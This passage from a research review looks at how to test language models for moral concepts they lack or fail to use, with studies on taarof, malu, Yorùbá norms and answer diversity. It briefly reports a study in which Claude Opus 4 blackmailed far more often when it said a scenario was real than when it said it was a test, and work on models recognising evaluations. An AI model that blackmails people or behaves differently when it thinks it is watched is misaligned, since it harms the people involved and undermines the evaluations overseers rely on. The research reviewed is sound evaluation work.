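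Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and neither did letting Qwen3-4B reason first. The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, so they may be even smaller in current ones.

A person's earlier behaviour can have a similar effect. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked eight small open models to act as characters facing a moral choice. One character, Alex, has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before choosing, the model read about an unrelated good, neutral or bad deed by the character. Gemma 2 9B's probability of choosing the most moral action was 15.4 points higher after a good deed than after a bad one. For the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, the difference was only 0.1 points.

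Alex's past is good evidence of what Alex will do, even though it is irrelevant to what Alex ought to do, so a model that treats the prompt as a story to continue would be right to take it into account. Shaw and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen's reasoning, which addressed how someone who had just had a bad experience with a messy roommate was likely to act. A probe may therefore measure what a model has learned to expect of people rather than what it treats as right.

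This distinction matters for any claim about the training corpus, since pretraining teaches a model what people tend to do as well as what they approve of. A researcher could check by asking the model both what Alex will do and what Alex should do. If only the first answer changed with Alex's past, the model could separate prediction from judgement. If both changed, Alex's past would be affecting the model's moral judgement too.

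### Models that notice the test

A dilemma with two labelled options looks like a test, and many models can recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people.

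Recognising a test can change both what a model says and what it chooses. Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave models a personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. The more questions a model saw at once, the easier it was to identify the test, and the more its answers moved towards traits that people admire. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a more serious example, from the blackmail scenario that Kutasov and colleagues later used. Claude Opus 4 was told to consider whether the situation was real. It committed blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. This comparison is partly a self-report, because it relies on what the model said it believed, but the difference is very large.

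The bigger risk in tests of moral concepts is that a model will recognize the test, search the story for something wrong, and so apply a concept it wouldn't otherwise use. It might notice the typist's employer in a test, for example, but miss him in a long message from a user asking for help with a resignation letter. Researchers can make recognition less likely by hiding the moral problem inside an ordinary task, and they can check the results against real conversations.

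### Judges with the same blind spots

Free answers avoid many of the problems of forced choices, but they need scoring. Researchers often score them with another language model, which may have been trained on much the same text and had similar post-training.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared how models rate themselves with how they write. Earlier studies had used personality tests written for people, so Contreras wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models rated themselves on these items, and human raters and a group of model judges scored 2,500 samples of the models' writing. On average, self-ratings had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human scores, although for verbosity it reached 0.40. Human and model judges agreed fairly well,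 at 0.51.

The models' self-ratings for responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' scores but at only 0.18 with the human scores. The difference remained after Contreras controlled for the length and formatting of the answers. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the models rated their own responsiveness fairly accurately, when they had mostly agreed with other models.

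A shared blind spot is especially harmful in a search for missing or unused concepts, because a judge that also fails to bring up a concept will give full marks to an answer that leaves it out. For example, a judge trained on text from before 1970 might well approve of advising the typist to rest and see a doctor. Huang and colleagues warn that using Claude to find values in Claude's own replies may introduce bias. Human reviewers found that 98.8 per cent of the values it extracted represented the conversation accurately, but this kind of check is better at catching wrong labels than missing ones.

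One alternative is to have people judge the answers. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, recruited nearly 600 judges for the experiment that hid morally relevant features among irrelevant details. Each judge saw pairs of answers and picked the one that had better identified what mattered, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 below a human answer, which means judges would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time. On standard vignettes it had scored 0.14 above, which means they would prefer it about 53 per cent of the time. The human answers were the best of several for each vignette, which made the comparison harder for the models.

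The judges can also miss what their own society overlooks. The judges in this experiment lived mostly in the United Kingdom, and they rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than other people's. Judges from several cultures, including people who have been in the position the scenario describes, would be more likely to notice what an answer leaves out.

Researchers can also test a model judge by deleting the part of each good answer that deals with one moral concern and checking whether the judge lowers the score. If deleting a point about privacy lowers the score but deleting one about filial duty doesn't, the judge's scores are reliable for privacy but can't show whether a model neglects filial duty.

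## Tests for a particular missing concept

A model that leaves a concept such as filial duty out of its answers may lack the concept, misapply it, or have it but not mention it. To tell these apart, researchers can choose one concept in advance and give the model a series of tasks that require an increasingly good grasp of the concept.

### Six tasks for one concept

Take *malu*, an Indonesian and Malay word that dictionaries translate as "shame" or "embarrassment". It is closer to a shared social awareness, as Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist, explains in *AI’s Fluency in Other Languages Hides a Western Worldview* (2026). A person might feel malu after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or because a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. A graded test for malu could look like this:

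| Task | What the model does | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the word | Picks *malu* out from made-up words that look Indonesian | The word is rare in its corpus, though the concept may be there without it |
| Define it | Explains it, including the part other people play | It has seen the word too seldom, or only beside a one-word translation |
| Sort new cases | Decides whether malu fits each of 40 new stories | It can repeat a definition but not apply it |
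| Tell it from its nearest translation | Sorts stories that fit malu but not "shame", or the reverse | It has put the English concept in place of the Indonesian one |
| Learn it from a few examples | Sorts new stories again after a definition and six labelled stories | The concept is missing, if the model can learn equally subtle distinctions that its corpus covers well |
| Use it unprompted | Gives advice on a problem that involves malu, when nobody has mentioned it | The concept is unused, if the model passed the sorting tasks |

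A model can fail an early task and pass a later one, for example if it has never seen the word but sorts well after six examples. It can also define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27 per cent of examples, where guessing would get 50 per cent wrong, and failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

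Teachers accept a good definition as evidence of understanding because people who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always spot one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference fails for models, which can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Some of the errors may be disputable, because the psychology examples were internet forum posts that experts had labelled for biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. None of the 32 concepts they tested was moral, but thick moral concepts are at least as easy to define correctly and still misapply.

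### Malu, taarof and ren

Researchers need to get the content of a test from people who know the concept well, or they will test their own translation of it. According to a summary on NSM Approach, a site for research on word meaning, the linguist Cliff Goddard (1997) glosses *malu* as "shame, propriety" and connects it with dignity and restrained speech. *Makna malu dalam Bahasa Indonesia* (Mulyadi, 1998) also links it to norms of polite speech and to how close people are to each other. On the island of Sulawesi, the related word *siri'* covers even more. In a case that Roettger Roessler describes in *Eyes of the Others*, one man said he had half died of *siri'*. Another, Bora, used the same word for a feeling that English speakers would probably call wounded honour. It led him to demand harsh compensation, and the village thought his demand was justified.

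These accounts suggest stories in which only one of the two concepts, malu or shame, applies. A young man who stays quiet in front of his grandparents' guests has done nothing to be ashamed of, but an Indonesian reader might well say that he shows a proper sense of malu. Indonesian speakers would have to confirm each story before anyone used it to score a model.

Barkin asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about malu in English and Indonesian. When he asked for a definition, they included its social side. When he used the word while describing a situation, all three treated malu as a private emotion. A typical answer called it a normal reaction and recommended self-reflection and building confidence. So the models could define malu, but they replaced it with its nearest translation when they had to apply the concept.

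This evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the concept is unused rather than missing. Barkin's article describes typical answers but gives no counts, and it includes no answers from Indonesians for comparison. An Indonesian counsellor might also tell a shy client to build confidence. According to the University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, the research began shortly after ChatGPT was released, so some answers may come from models that are now several generations old.

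Researchers have much better data on *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness. People who follow it decline an offer before accepting it, play down compliments and insist on paying, even when a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time". *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) contains 450 role-play scenarios. The prompts said that the conversation took place in Iran but never mentioned taarof, so they tested whether a model would use the concept without being told to. In 30 per cent of the scenarios taarof would be out of place, as when an employee has brought everyone a special tea from home and refusing it could seem disrespectful.

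The five models behaved appropriately in 34 to 42 per cent of scenarios that called for taarof, compared with 81.8 per cent for native Persian speakers, 60 per cent for people of Iranian heritage and 42.3 per cent for non-Iranians. Like most of the non-Iranians, the models were following a different idea of politeness. A general politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, although only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations.

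Two further experiments indicate that much of this was a failure to use a concept the models already had. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. These models must have learned a good deal about taarof that the English prompts didn't bring out. Llama 3 gained only about 13 points from translation, but twelve worked examples in the prompt raised its score from 37.2 to 57.6 per cent. The researchers think the examples activated knowledge the model already had, but the examples may instead have taught it a simple rule, such as "refuse first". Scenarios where taarof is out of place can expose a model that has learned only such a rule. Llama 3 passed this check after fine-tuning on preference pairs. It scored 79.5 per cent where taarof was called for, and its score where taarof was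 out of place rose from 63 to 70 per cent.

Some correct answers were given for the wrong reason. In one scenario GPT-4o rightly insisted on paying for a friend's dinner, but explained that the friend was a woman and that men customarily pay. In that scenario, taarof calls for the same behaviour whether the friend is a man or a woman. A test that scores only behaviour would credit GPT-4o with understanding taarof when it was applying a gender stereotype, so researchers should include cases in which taarof and the stereotype lead to different behaviour.

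*AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) has the best design for telling a concept from its nearest translation. It contains 65 questions about Yorùbá norms and taboos, each with three possible answers: the Yorùbá norm, the advice a mainstream chatbot gave when every cultural detail was removed from the question, and a false norm that sounds Yorùbá. In one question, an elder walks into a room where Ade is sitting. The Yorùbá norm is that Ade must greet the elder at once, the general advice is that whoever comes in usually speaks first, and the false norm is that Ade must not speak until the elder has acknowledged him. The wrong answer a model picks therefore shows whether it applied general habits or misidentified the Yorùbá norm.

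GPT-5 answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly in English and 89 per cent in Yorùbá, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 86 and 52 per cent. Nearly all the extra errors in Yorùbá were false norms. Llama chose those in 5 per cent of the English questions and 38 per cent of the Yorùbá ones, but it chose the common-sense answer in 9 per cent of questions in both languages. Gali and colleagues attribute the decline to cultural confusion, but Llama knew most of these norms in English, so its weak Yorùbá is a more likely cause. The scores may also be too high. The researchers wrote the correct answer as the first option, and the sample reply in their prompt was "A". Unless they shuffled the options before testing, a tendency to choose A would have raised any model's score.

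Using the local language improved models' performance on taarof but worsened it on Yorùbá norms, probably because the tests require different things. The AfriNORM prompt states that the scenario is Yorùbá and lists the answers, so the model only has to read well and recognise the norm. In the taarof scenarios, the model has to recall the norm on its own, and Persian text serves as a reminder.

Researchers can make the same substitution as the models. *PICACO* (2025), a paper on aligning models with several values at once, treats the Confucian virtue *ren* as equivalent to "Benevolence" in a standard psychological list of values, but in the same passage describes ren as rooted in respect for family. Suppose a man neglects his elderly father while he runs a charity for strangers. Many English speakers would call him benevolent, but a Confucian could reasonably deny that he has ren. A model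 that couldn't tell the two concepts apart would get full marks on a benchmark that scored ren as benevolence.

The answer a developer should want isn't always obvious. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* that answers in two languages can disagree purely because a word and its usual translation mean different things. In such cases, a developer who wants the same answer in every language is asking the model to ignore that difference.

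### Measuring how a concept's moral standing changed

Researchers can't ask native speakers about historical gaps, so they have tried to measure moral change from dated text. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) starts from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. A separate set of vectors for each decade from 1800 to 1999 makes it possible to track how a word such as "slavery" moved relative to others.

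Their reference points were words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which psychologists had sorted into virtues and vices, plus an equal number of emotionally neutral words. The method asks whether a word is morally relevant at all, then whether it is positive or negative, and then which of ten finer categories it belongs to, such as fairness or betrayal. At each stage it compares the word's vector q with the average vector of each class c:

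p(c) ∝ exp(−distance from q to the average of class c)

If "slavery" is 1.2 from the average virtue and 1.0 from the average vice, the two terms are e^−1.2 = 0.30 and e^−1.0 = 0.37, and the probability that it counts as a vice is 0.37 / 0.67, or 55 per cent. In the results, slavery starts near the border between virtue and vice around 1800 and moves towards vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. Democracy becomes more positive and more closely associated with fairness.

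Nobody polled moral opinion in 1800, so most of the checks use modern data. Xie and colleagues removed one dictionary word at a time and had the method classify it as a virtue or a vice from 1990s text. It was right 90 per cent of the time. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant words are, and at 0.48 with how acceptable people in a 2013 survey of 40 countries found topics such as abortion and gambling. But the second correlation covered only eight topics, and one that size would often occur by chance. The researchers checked one finding, that abstract words gained moral relevance faster than concrete ones, by shuffling the order of the decades, and confirmed that the effect disappeared.

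Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, present a more elaborate method called HistMoral. It starts from a survey, carried out between 2011 and 2018, in which people saw a word and gave the first words that came to mind. If T is the number of responses to a word, M the number that are moral terms, and P and N the numbers of positive and negative ones, then

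moral relevance = M / T

moral polarity = (P − N) / 2T + ½

Suppose "smoking" gets 100 responses, of which 5 are positive moral terms and 25 are negative. Its relevance is 0.30 and its polarity is 0.40, which is slightly negative because 0.5 is neutral. Nobody ran such a survey in 1850, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict these scores from American text of the 2000s, using which words occur together and what they mean in context. They then applied it to text from each decade back to the 1850s.

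They held out a fifth of the surveyed words, and the predictions for these had a correlation of 0.67 with the real scores, accounting for about 45 per cent of the variation. For earlier decades they chose test items that previous research had already described as moralised. These included 22 diseases, which they compared with random words from the same decades in a thousand separate draws. Diseases scored as more morally relevant, even when the comparison words were equally unpleasant. Political leaders scored higher than common first names, and countries scored slightly higher in wartime than in peacetime. These checks show that the method finds moral change where historians would expect it, but not how often it finds change that never happened.

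HistMoral also has a problem similar to leakage. BERT, the program that represents each word's meaning, learned from modern text, and the network learned how wording relates to morality in the 2000s, so HistMoral's picture of 1850 may be too modern. Xie and colleagues avoided part of this problem by computing their vectors from each decade's text, but their list of virtues and vices is also modern.

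These methods can help choose test items for historical-text models. Researchers could pick words whose moral associations changed sharply after a model's cutoff, with words that hardly changed as controls. But the methods track words, and a word's meaning can change independently of attitudes to what it now names. Xie and colleagues' results show "gay" as morally irrelevant until recent decades because the word used to mean "lively", though people before 1930 certainly had moral views about same-sex relations. If nobody had yet coined a word for a concept, the methods have nothing to track, so researchers have to introduce the concept themselves and see how the model responds.

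### Supplying a concept the model has no word for

When a test supplies a concept, the model may fail to attach it to a new word, or it may understand the concept but keep answering as it did before.

Experiments with invented words bear on the first problem. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's vector. They used 2,100 examples in which a request ended with "Give me a [new word] answer" and the reply had some property, such as being a single sentence, flattering the user or being wrong. On average over seven properties, the new word moved the model's answers 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples.

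Because the rest of the model stayed fixed, it must already have been able to produce these kinds of answers given the right input. The same method could test whether a model trained on old text can draw a particular moral distinction. If training one new vector let the model sort cases it had never seen, it would already have learned enough from the old text to draw the distinction with the right input. A failure would be weaker evidence, since a single vector might not be enough. The seven properties concern the style or correctness of an answer, so it is unknown how well the method works for moral distinctions.

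The model could often describe its new word, and Hewitt and colleagues tested the descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the word. Longer descriptions had 83 per cent of the full effect on average. Some of the model's synonyms made no sense to people, such as "lack" for the single-sentence word. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 43 sentences to 16, and also shortened the replies of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model's definition of a word can therefore match how it uses the word and still mean little to a human reader.

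Learning from examples in the prompt depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well with ten examples, but Gemma did far worse with them than with a trained vector. If a small historical-text model can't learn a concept from a few examples, the cause may be its size. An unfamiliar word can also lower a model's performance by itself. According to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that replacing a single word in a sentence with a new near-synonym nearly halved the quality of machine translation.

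*Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), the classic study of habit, took eleven tasks that models did well and changed a rule in each. In one, the models added numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so that 14 + 27 is 42 instead of 41. GPT-4 and three other models of the time did much worse under the changed rules, and in arithmetic some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The researchers also used simple questions to check whether the models understood the new rules. For base 9, they asked for the number that follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so it had understood the new rules but often failed to apply them to harder tasks. Providing up to sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it.

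The study's logic task comes closest to moral reasoning. Models had to determine what followed from a set of premises, whether or not the premises were true. They did better when the premises matched their beliefs about the world, and when the right answer matched whether they believed the conclusion. A model could likewise interpret an unfamiliar moral definition correctly and still give the verdict it would have given without it.

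Later work suggests that some of these failures came from trouble carrying out the steps. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models letter puzzles based on a scrambled alphabet, and only the models' scores fell sharply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code, which helped it count positions in the scrambled alphabet. Models that now prove new theorems can clearly follow unfamiliar rules in mathematics, but that doesn't show whether they would follow a rule that conflicts with a moral habit.

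A moral version is easy to construct by describing a society in which the person who gives a present must thank the person who accepts it. A guest accepts a present and walks off without either person speaking. The model is first asked who owes thanks in this society, to check that it understood the rule, and then who behaved badly. If it answers "the giver" to the first question but blames the guest in the second, it has applied the familiar custom instead of the stated rule.

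### A hypothetical test with "genocide"

The Polish-Jewish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944, from the Greek for a people and the Latin for killing. The concept makes a good test for a model trained only on text up to 1930, because genocides happened long before the word existed. In 1915, for example, the historian Arnold Toynbee published a pamphlet in English on the killing of the Armenians, subtitled *The Murder of a Nation*. The training text would therefore contain cases, and some attempts to say what was special about them, but no settled term. The following design and all its results are invented.

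Researchers write 40 pairs of short stories about imaginary peoples. Both stories in a pair have the same number of deaths, but the killers aim to destroy a group as such in only one of them. For example, an army kills 3,000 members of a river people in both stories of one pair. In the first story, the general wants their harbour and stops when it surrenders. In the second, he wants none of them left and sends soldiers after families who moved away years ago. The model has to say which story fits the concept.

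If the genocidal story in every pair were crueller than the other, or used the word "exterminate", the model could choose correctly just by matching that story with "massacre" or "extermination", the nearest words in its corpus. So in some pairs, the killers in the other story should also wipe out a whole village, but for a different reason, such as to silence witnesses. The genocidal story should come first in 20 of the 40 pairs, so that always choosing the first story scores only 20.

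The model goes through the pairs under three conditions, each time in a fresh conversation:

- *No help*: the prompt asks which story is a case of genocide and explains nothing.
- *Definition*: the prompt first explains that genocide means acting with the aim of destroying a people or religious group as such.
- *Invented word*: the prompt gives the same definition for a meaningless word, such as "brellick".

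A model that guesses gets 20 pairs right on average. It gets 27 or more right about 2 per cent of the time and 13 or fewer equally often, so the two-sided probability of a result at least that far from 20 is about 0.04. Researchers could reasonably treat 27 or more as a pass. A model that scores below 27 might not be guessing, since one that is right 70 per cent of the time would still score below 27 in about three tests out of ten.

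Some possible results, in pairs correct out of 40, would mean quite different things:

| No help | Definition | Invented word | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 31 | 30 | The model lacked the word but can apply the concept once it has a definition |
| 32 | 34 | 31 | Something in the word itself helps, perhaps because of leakage |
| 21 | 33 | 22 | The definition works only with the real word, or the invented one is a distraction |
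| 20 | 22 | 21 | The concept is missing, or the model is too weak for the test |

The scores in the top row would be evidence against a missing concept. To test whether the definition made the difference, researchers would look at the pairs where the two conditions gave different results. If the model got 13 pairs right only with the definition and 3 right only without it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2 per cent of the time.

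A model could pass the test because later text leaked into its training data. Some later knowledge reached talkie, for example, and a few pages about the Nuremberg trials or the Genocide Convention of 1948 could teach a model the word "genocide". A high score without help would suggest leakage but not prove it, because a model that has seen "regicide" and "genealogy" might work out the meaning from the roots. Researchers should search the corpus for "genocide" and write the definition in their own words, since leaked text could contain the Convention's definition. With the invented word, the model gets no help from the name, but leaked discussions of the idea could still help it, so researchers would also have to look for later writing on the subject that never uses the term.

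A small model may fail the test because it loses track of who wanted what in two stories, whatever the subject, rather than because it lacks the concept of genocide. One control is a second set of 40 pairs, equally long, about a distinction that also depends on the killer's aim but was familiar in 1930, such as assassination. In both stories of a pair, someone shoots a minister, in one to bring down the government and in the other over a gambling debt. The model should also pass a comprehension check on the genocide stories, such as a question about what the general wanted, and talkie's modern twin should be able to do the main task. If the old model can sort the assassination pairs, passes the comprehension check and still can't sort the genocide pairs after a definition and several examples, the case for a missing concept is strong.

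Sorting the pairs correctly doesn't show that the model sees a moral difference between them. Lemkin thought that destroying a people was a distinct crime because it also deprived the rest of humanity of whatever that people would have contributed. Before showing the model any definition, researchers could ask it which of the two generals did the greater wrong and why. If it condemns both equally because both killed 3,000 people, the model may be able to draw Lemkin's distinction but give it no moral weight.

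## Which options a model proposes when none are listed

A multiple-choice dilemma can't show which actions a model would have proposed, because its author has already listed the options. If researchers ask whether the typist with the persistent employer should put up with him or resign, a model that would have suggested organising with the other typists has no chance to do so. Adding that option would only show whether the model approves of it.

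Few existing tests avoid this problem. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one had models give verdicts on cases, and only two let a model act in a changing situation instead of answering fixed questions. Nearly all the papers also presented scenarios with the morally relevant facts already picked out, which the survey compares to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. If the options are listed too, the model has much less left to work out.

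### What comes to people's minds

People don't consider every possible action either. Someone whose car breaks down on the way to the airport could take a taxi, sell the car in exchange for a lift, or hijack the next car, but most people would think only of the taxi and a few similar solutions. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) describes an experiment on this. Participants judged whether 144 actions were possible in situations like the breakdown. Half of the participants had only a second and a half to answer, and they called immoral or irrational actions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time. Participants with unlimited time rarely did. Watkins and Brandt replicated the effect for immoral actions in *The moral landscape of war* (2019).

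Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely and generally valuable. They think this habit exists mainly to help people make decisions, and they call our basic sense of what is possible "a first draft of what we would choose" (quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Choice and Memory*). Nine experiments with 3,972 Americans, reported in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them*, suggest that options come to mind according to how good they have generally been, and that people work out the likely consequences only when they choose among them. This saves effort most of the time, but it can lead people to overlook an action that is usually a bad idea but right in the current situation.

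Kirfel, Mandelkern and Phillips (2025), in *Representations of what's possible reflect others' epistemic states*, used an open question that would also suit language models. They gave 420 people descriptions of short situations, such as a hiker lost in the Canadian wilderness, and asked them to name five things the character could do and then to rate each suggestion from 0 to 100 for how probable, how morally acceptable and how normal it was. When the character knew all the relevant facts, people's first suggestion had the highest average rating, or tied for it, 49 per cent of the time. When the character lacked a relevant fact, such as that there was a town five miles away, the figure was 43 per cent. Probability and normality each helped predict how early a suggestion came. Morality had a clear effect of its own only when the character lacked information, so this experiment is weaker evidence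 for a separate influence of morality than the one with hurried judgements.

The options people think of also affect their verdicts. In a second experiment, 401 people judged whether a character *had* to do what he did. The more likely a suggestion from the first experiment was to be better than the character's action, the less they agreed that he had to do it (a correlation of about −0.9). If models judge in a similar way, thinking of few options would change their verdicts too. For example, a model that thought of no alternative to resigning would more readily accept that Carmita Wood had to leave Cornell.

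A model learns from text by people who consider only a few of the possible actions, so it may reproduce their shortlists. A short list isn't a defect in itself, because many possible actions are too harmful or impractical to be worth suggesting. A list would be evidence of a limit if it were shorter than people's lists, or if it left out an action that people somewhere would suggest immediately.

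### Collecting and grouping the answers

To test whether a model proposes only a narrow range of actions, researchers can describe a situation without listing any options and ask what the person in it could do. They ask the model a few hundred times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. They also ask people from several cultures, in their own languages. The simplest version asks for one action per answer.

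Readers then group the answers by what they propose, without knowing which came from the model. "Have a quiet word with him" and "tell him politely that it must stop" are the same option. "Complain to the head of the firm" and "complain to the head of the firm with the other typists" share most of their words but are different options, because a group can do things that one employee can't. Before seeing the results, the researchers should decide how finely to divide the options. They should also have readers from each culture do some of the grouping. An English reader might file "ask an uncle to speak to him" under "tell your family", while an Indonesian reader might see the uncle as a mediator with standing of his own.

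It is better to compare 200 answers from a model with one answer each from 200 people than with the answers of a single person, because many different users will receive the model's advice. Comparing the model with one person would also be unfair to that person, who can't answer the same question 200 times without remembering the earlier answers. The two samples have to be the same size, since a larger sample nearly always contains more options.

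### How many answers are enough

If an option has probability p of appearing in any one answer, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An option with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each answer has only about a 40 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 50 answers. Raising that to 95 per cent takes 299 answers, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is 298.1. An option with a 5 per cent chance per answer needs 59. The same formula gives a probable upper limit on the rate of an option that never appears. If none of 200 answers suggests asking an uncle to mediate, the model's rate for that option is probably below 1.5 per cent. The rate may not be zero, but it would be clearly lower than the rate in a country where a fifth of people suggested it.

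Researchers also want to know how much they have missed. A method that Alan Turing devised for codebreaking, and that his colleague I. J. Good later published, estimates this from the options that have appeared exactly once:

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of options seen once and n is the number of answers. Suppose 200 answers contain 30 different options, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice. The *Good–Turing estimate* is 12 / 200, or 6 per cent, so about 6 per cent of further answers should propose an option not yet on the list. This works because if we set aside each answer in turn and compare it with the other 199, exactly 12 of the 200 propose an option that the others don't.

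The *Chao1 estimate*, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area, gives the total number of options. It also uses f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

total ≈ options seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example this is 30 + 144 / 12 = 42, so about 12 options have yet to appear. Together they make up the unseen 6 per cent, an average of half a per cent each, and it would take about 600 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing any particular one. The estimate of 42 is best treated as a minimum, because many extremely rare options would leave hardly any trace in 200 answers.

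The estimate also depends heavily on the grouping. If a reader decides that one of the options seen twice is two different options, there are now 31 options, 14 seen once and 5 seen twice, and the estimate rises from 42 to about 51. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation with groupings by several readers and report the range.

All these figures describe one model's answers to one prompt with one set of sampling settings. They don't show what the model would propose if the typist's sister asked the question, if the firm were the only employer in town, or if the typist didn't know that two colleagues had left for the same reason. Twenty versions of the story with 200 answers each would be more informative than 4,000 answers to one version. As with individual answers, if many options appear in only one of the twenty versions, more versions would probably produce new ones.

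### How uniform are models' answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of uniform answers. It collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open requests from real users, such as a request for a motto for a social media page. Each answer was converted into numbers representing its meaning, and answers were compared on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese company wrote an identical motto. When all 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, the answers appeared to form two groups on a chart, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

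Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores make answers look more uniform than they are. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even if they express quite different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the uniformity it reported remains after this correction. Similarity scores can't replace grouping moral advice by content, because "complain to the firm" and "complain to the union" would probably score as near duplicates.

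Schaeffer and colleagues then had a model sort 750 new metaphors, from 15 models, by what each compared time to. They found 37 comparisons. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers and the weaver in 13.6 per cent, and most of the others were rare. The candle, for instance, appeared in 17 answers, so a random sample of 50 would miss it nearly a third of the time. To describe such a lopsided distribution with one number, they used

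effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of each comparison. Ten equally common options have an effective number of 10, while two options with shares of 90 and 10 per cent have an effective number of 1.4. The metaphors scored 6.2 overall but only 1.9 among answers that gave a single metaphor. The models could therefore produce dozens of comparisons, but a user who asked once would most likely get the river.

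Neither study compared models with people, who have also long compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they didn't use the answers as a baseline. Anyone collecting moral options from people would face the same problem and might have to interview them in person. It is also unclear how far results about metaphors and mottos carry over to moral advice. The most relevant evidence is that, during post-training, Olmo 3 lost most of the variety in its answers to questions about contested values.

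### Getting a wider range

Jiang and colleagues found that changing how a model samples its words did little. When they used min-p sampling, which is meant to allow more variety without producing nonsense, 61 per cent of pairs still exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure isn't evidence against other methods.

They tried rewording the request to encourage originality instead. In one version they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the share of answers that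 fitted no category roughly doubled.

Of the original 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those answers. Five of the models wrote most of these lists, so part of the extra variety may come from those models. Still, the result suggests that researchers should ask for ten courses of action as well as for one. If "organise with the other typists" regularly appears on lists of ten but never as a single answer, the model can propose it, and the narrowness is in which option it puts first. Researchers could also ask what a union organiser, a grandmother or a lawyer would suggest. Mentioning a union organiser is a strong hint, however, so an option that appears only then is better evidence that the model has a concept it doesn't normally use than that it considers a wide range of options by default.

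Combining several models may add less variety than expected, because they tend to favour the same answers. Post-training may be partly responsible. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that the models developers use as judges agreed less well with people when the answers were of similar quality. If such a judge scores one of two equally good suggestions higher, training on its scores will teach a model to prefer that suggestion.

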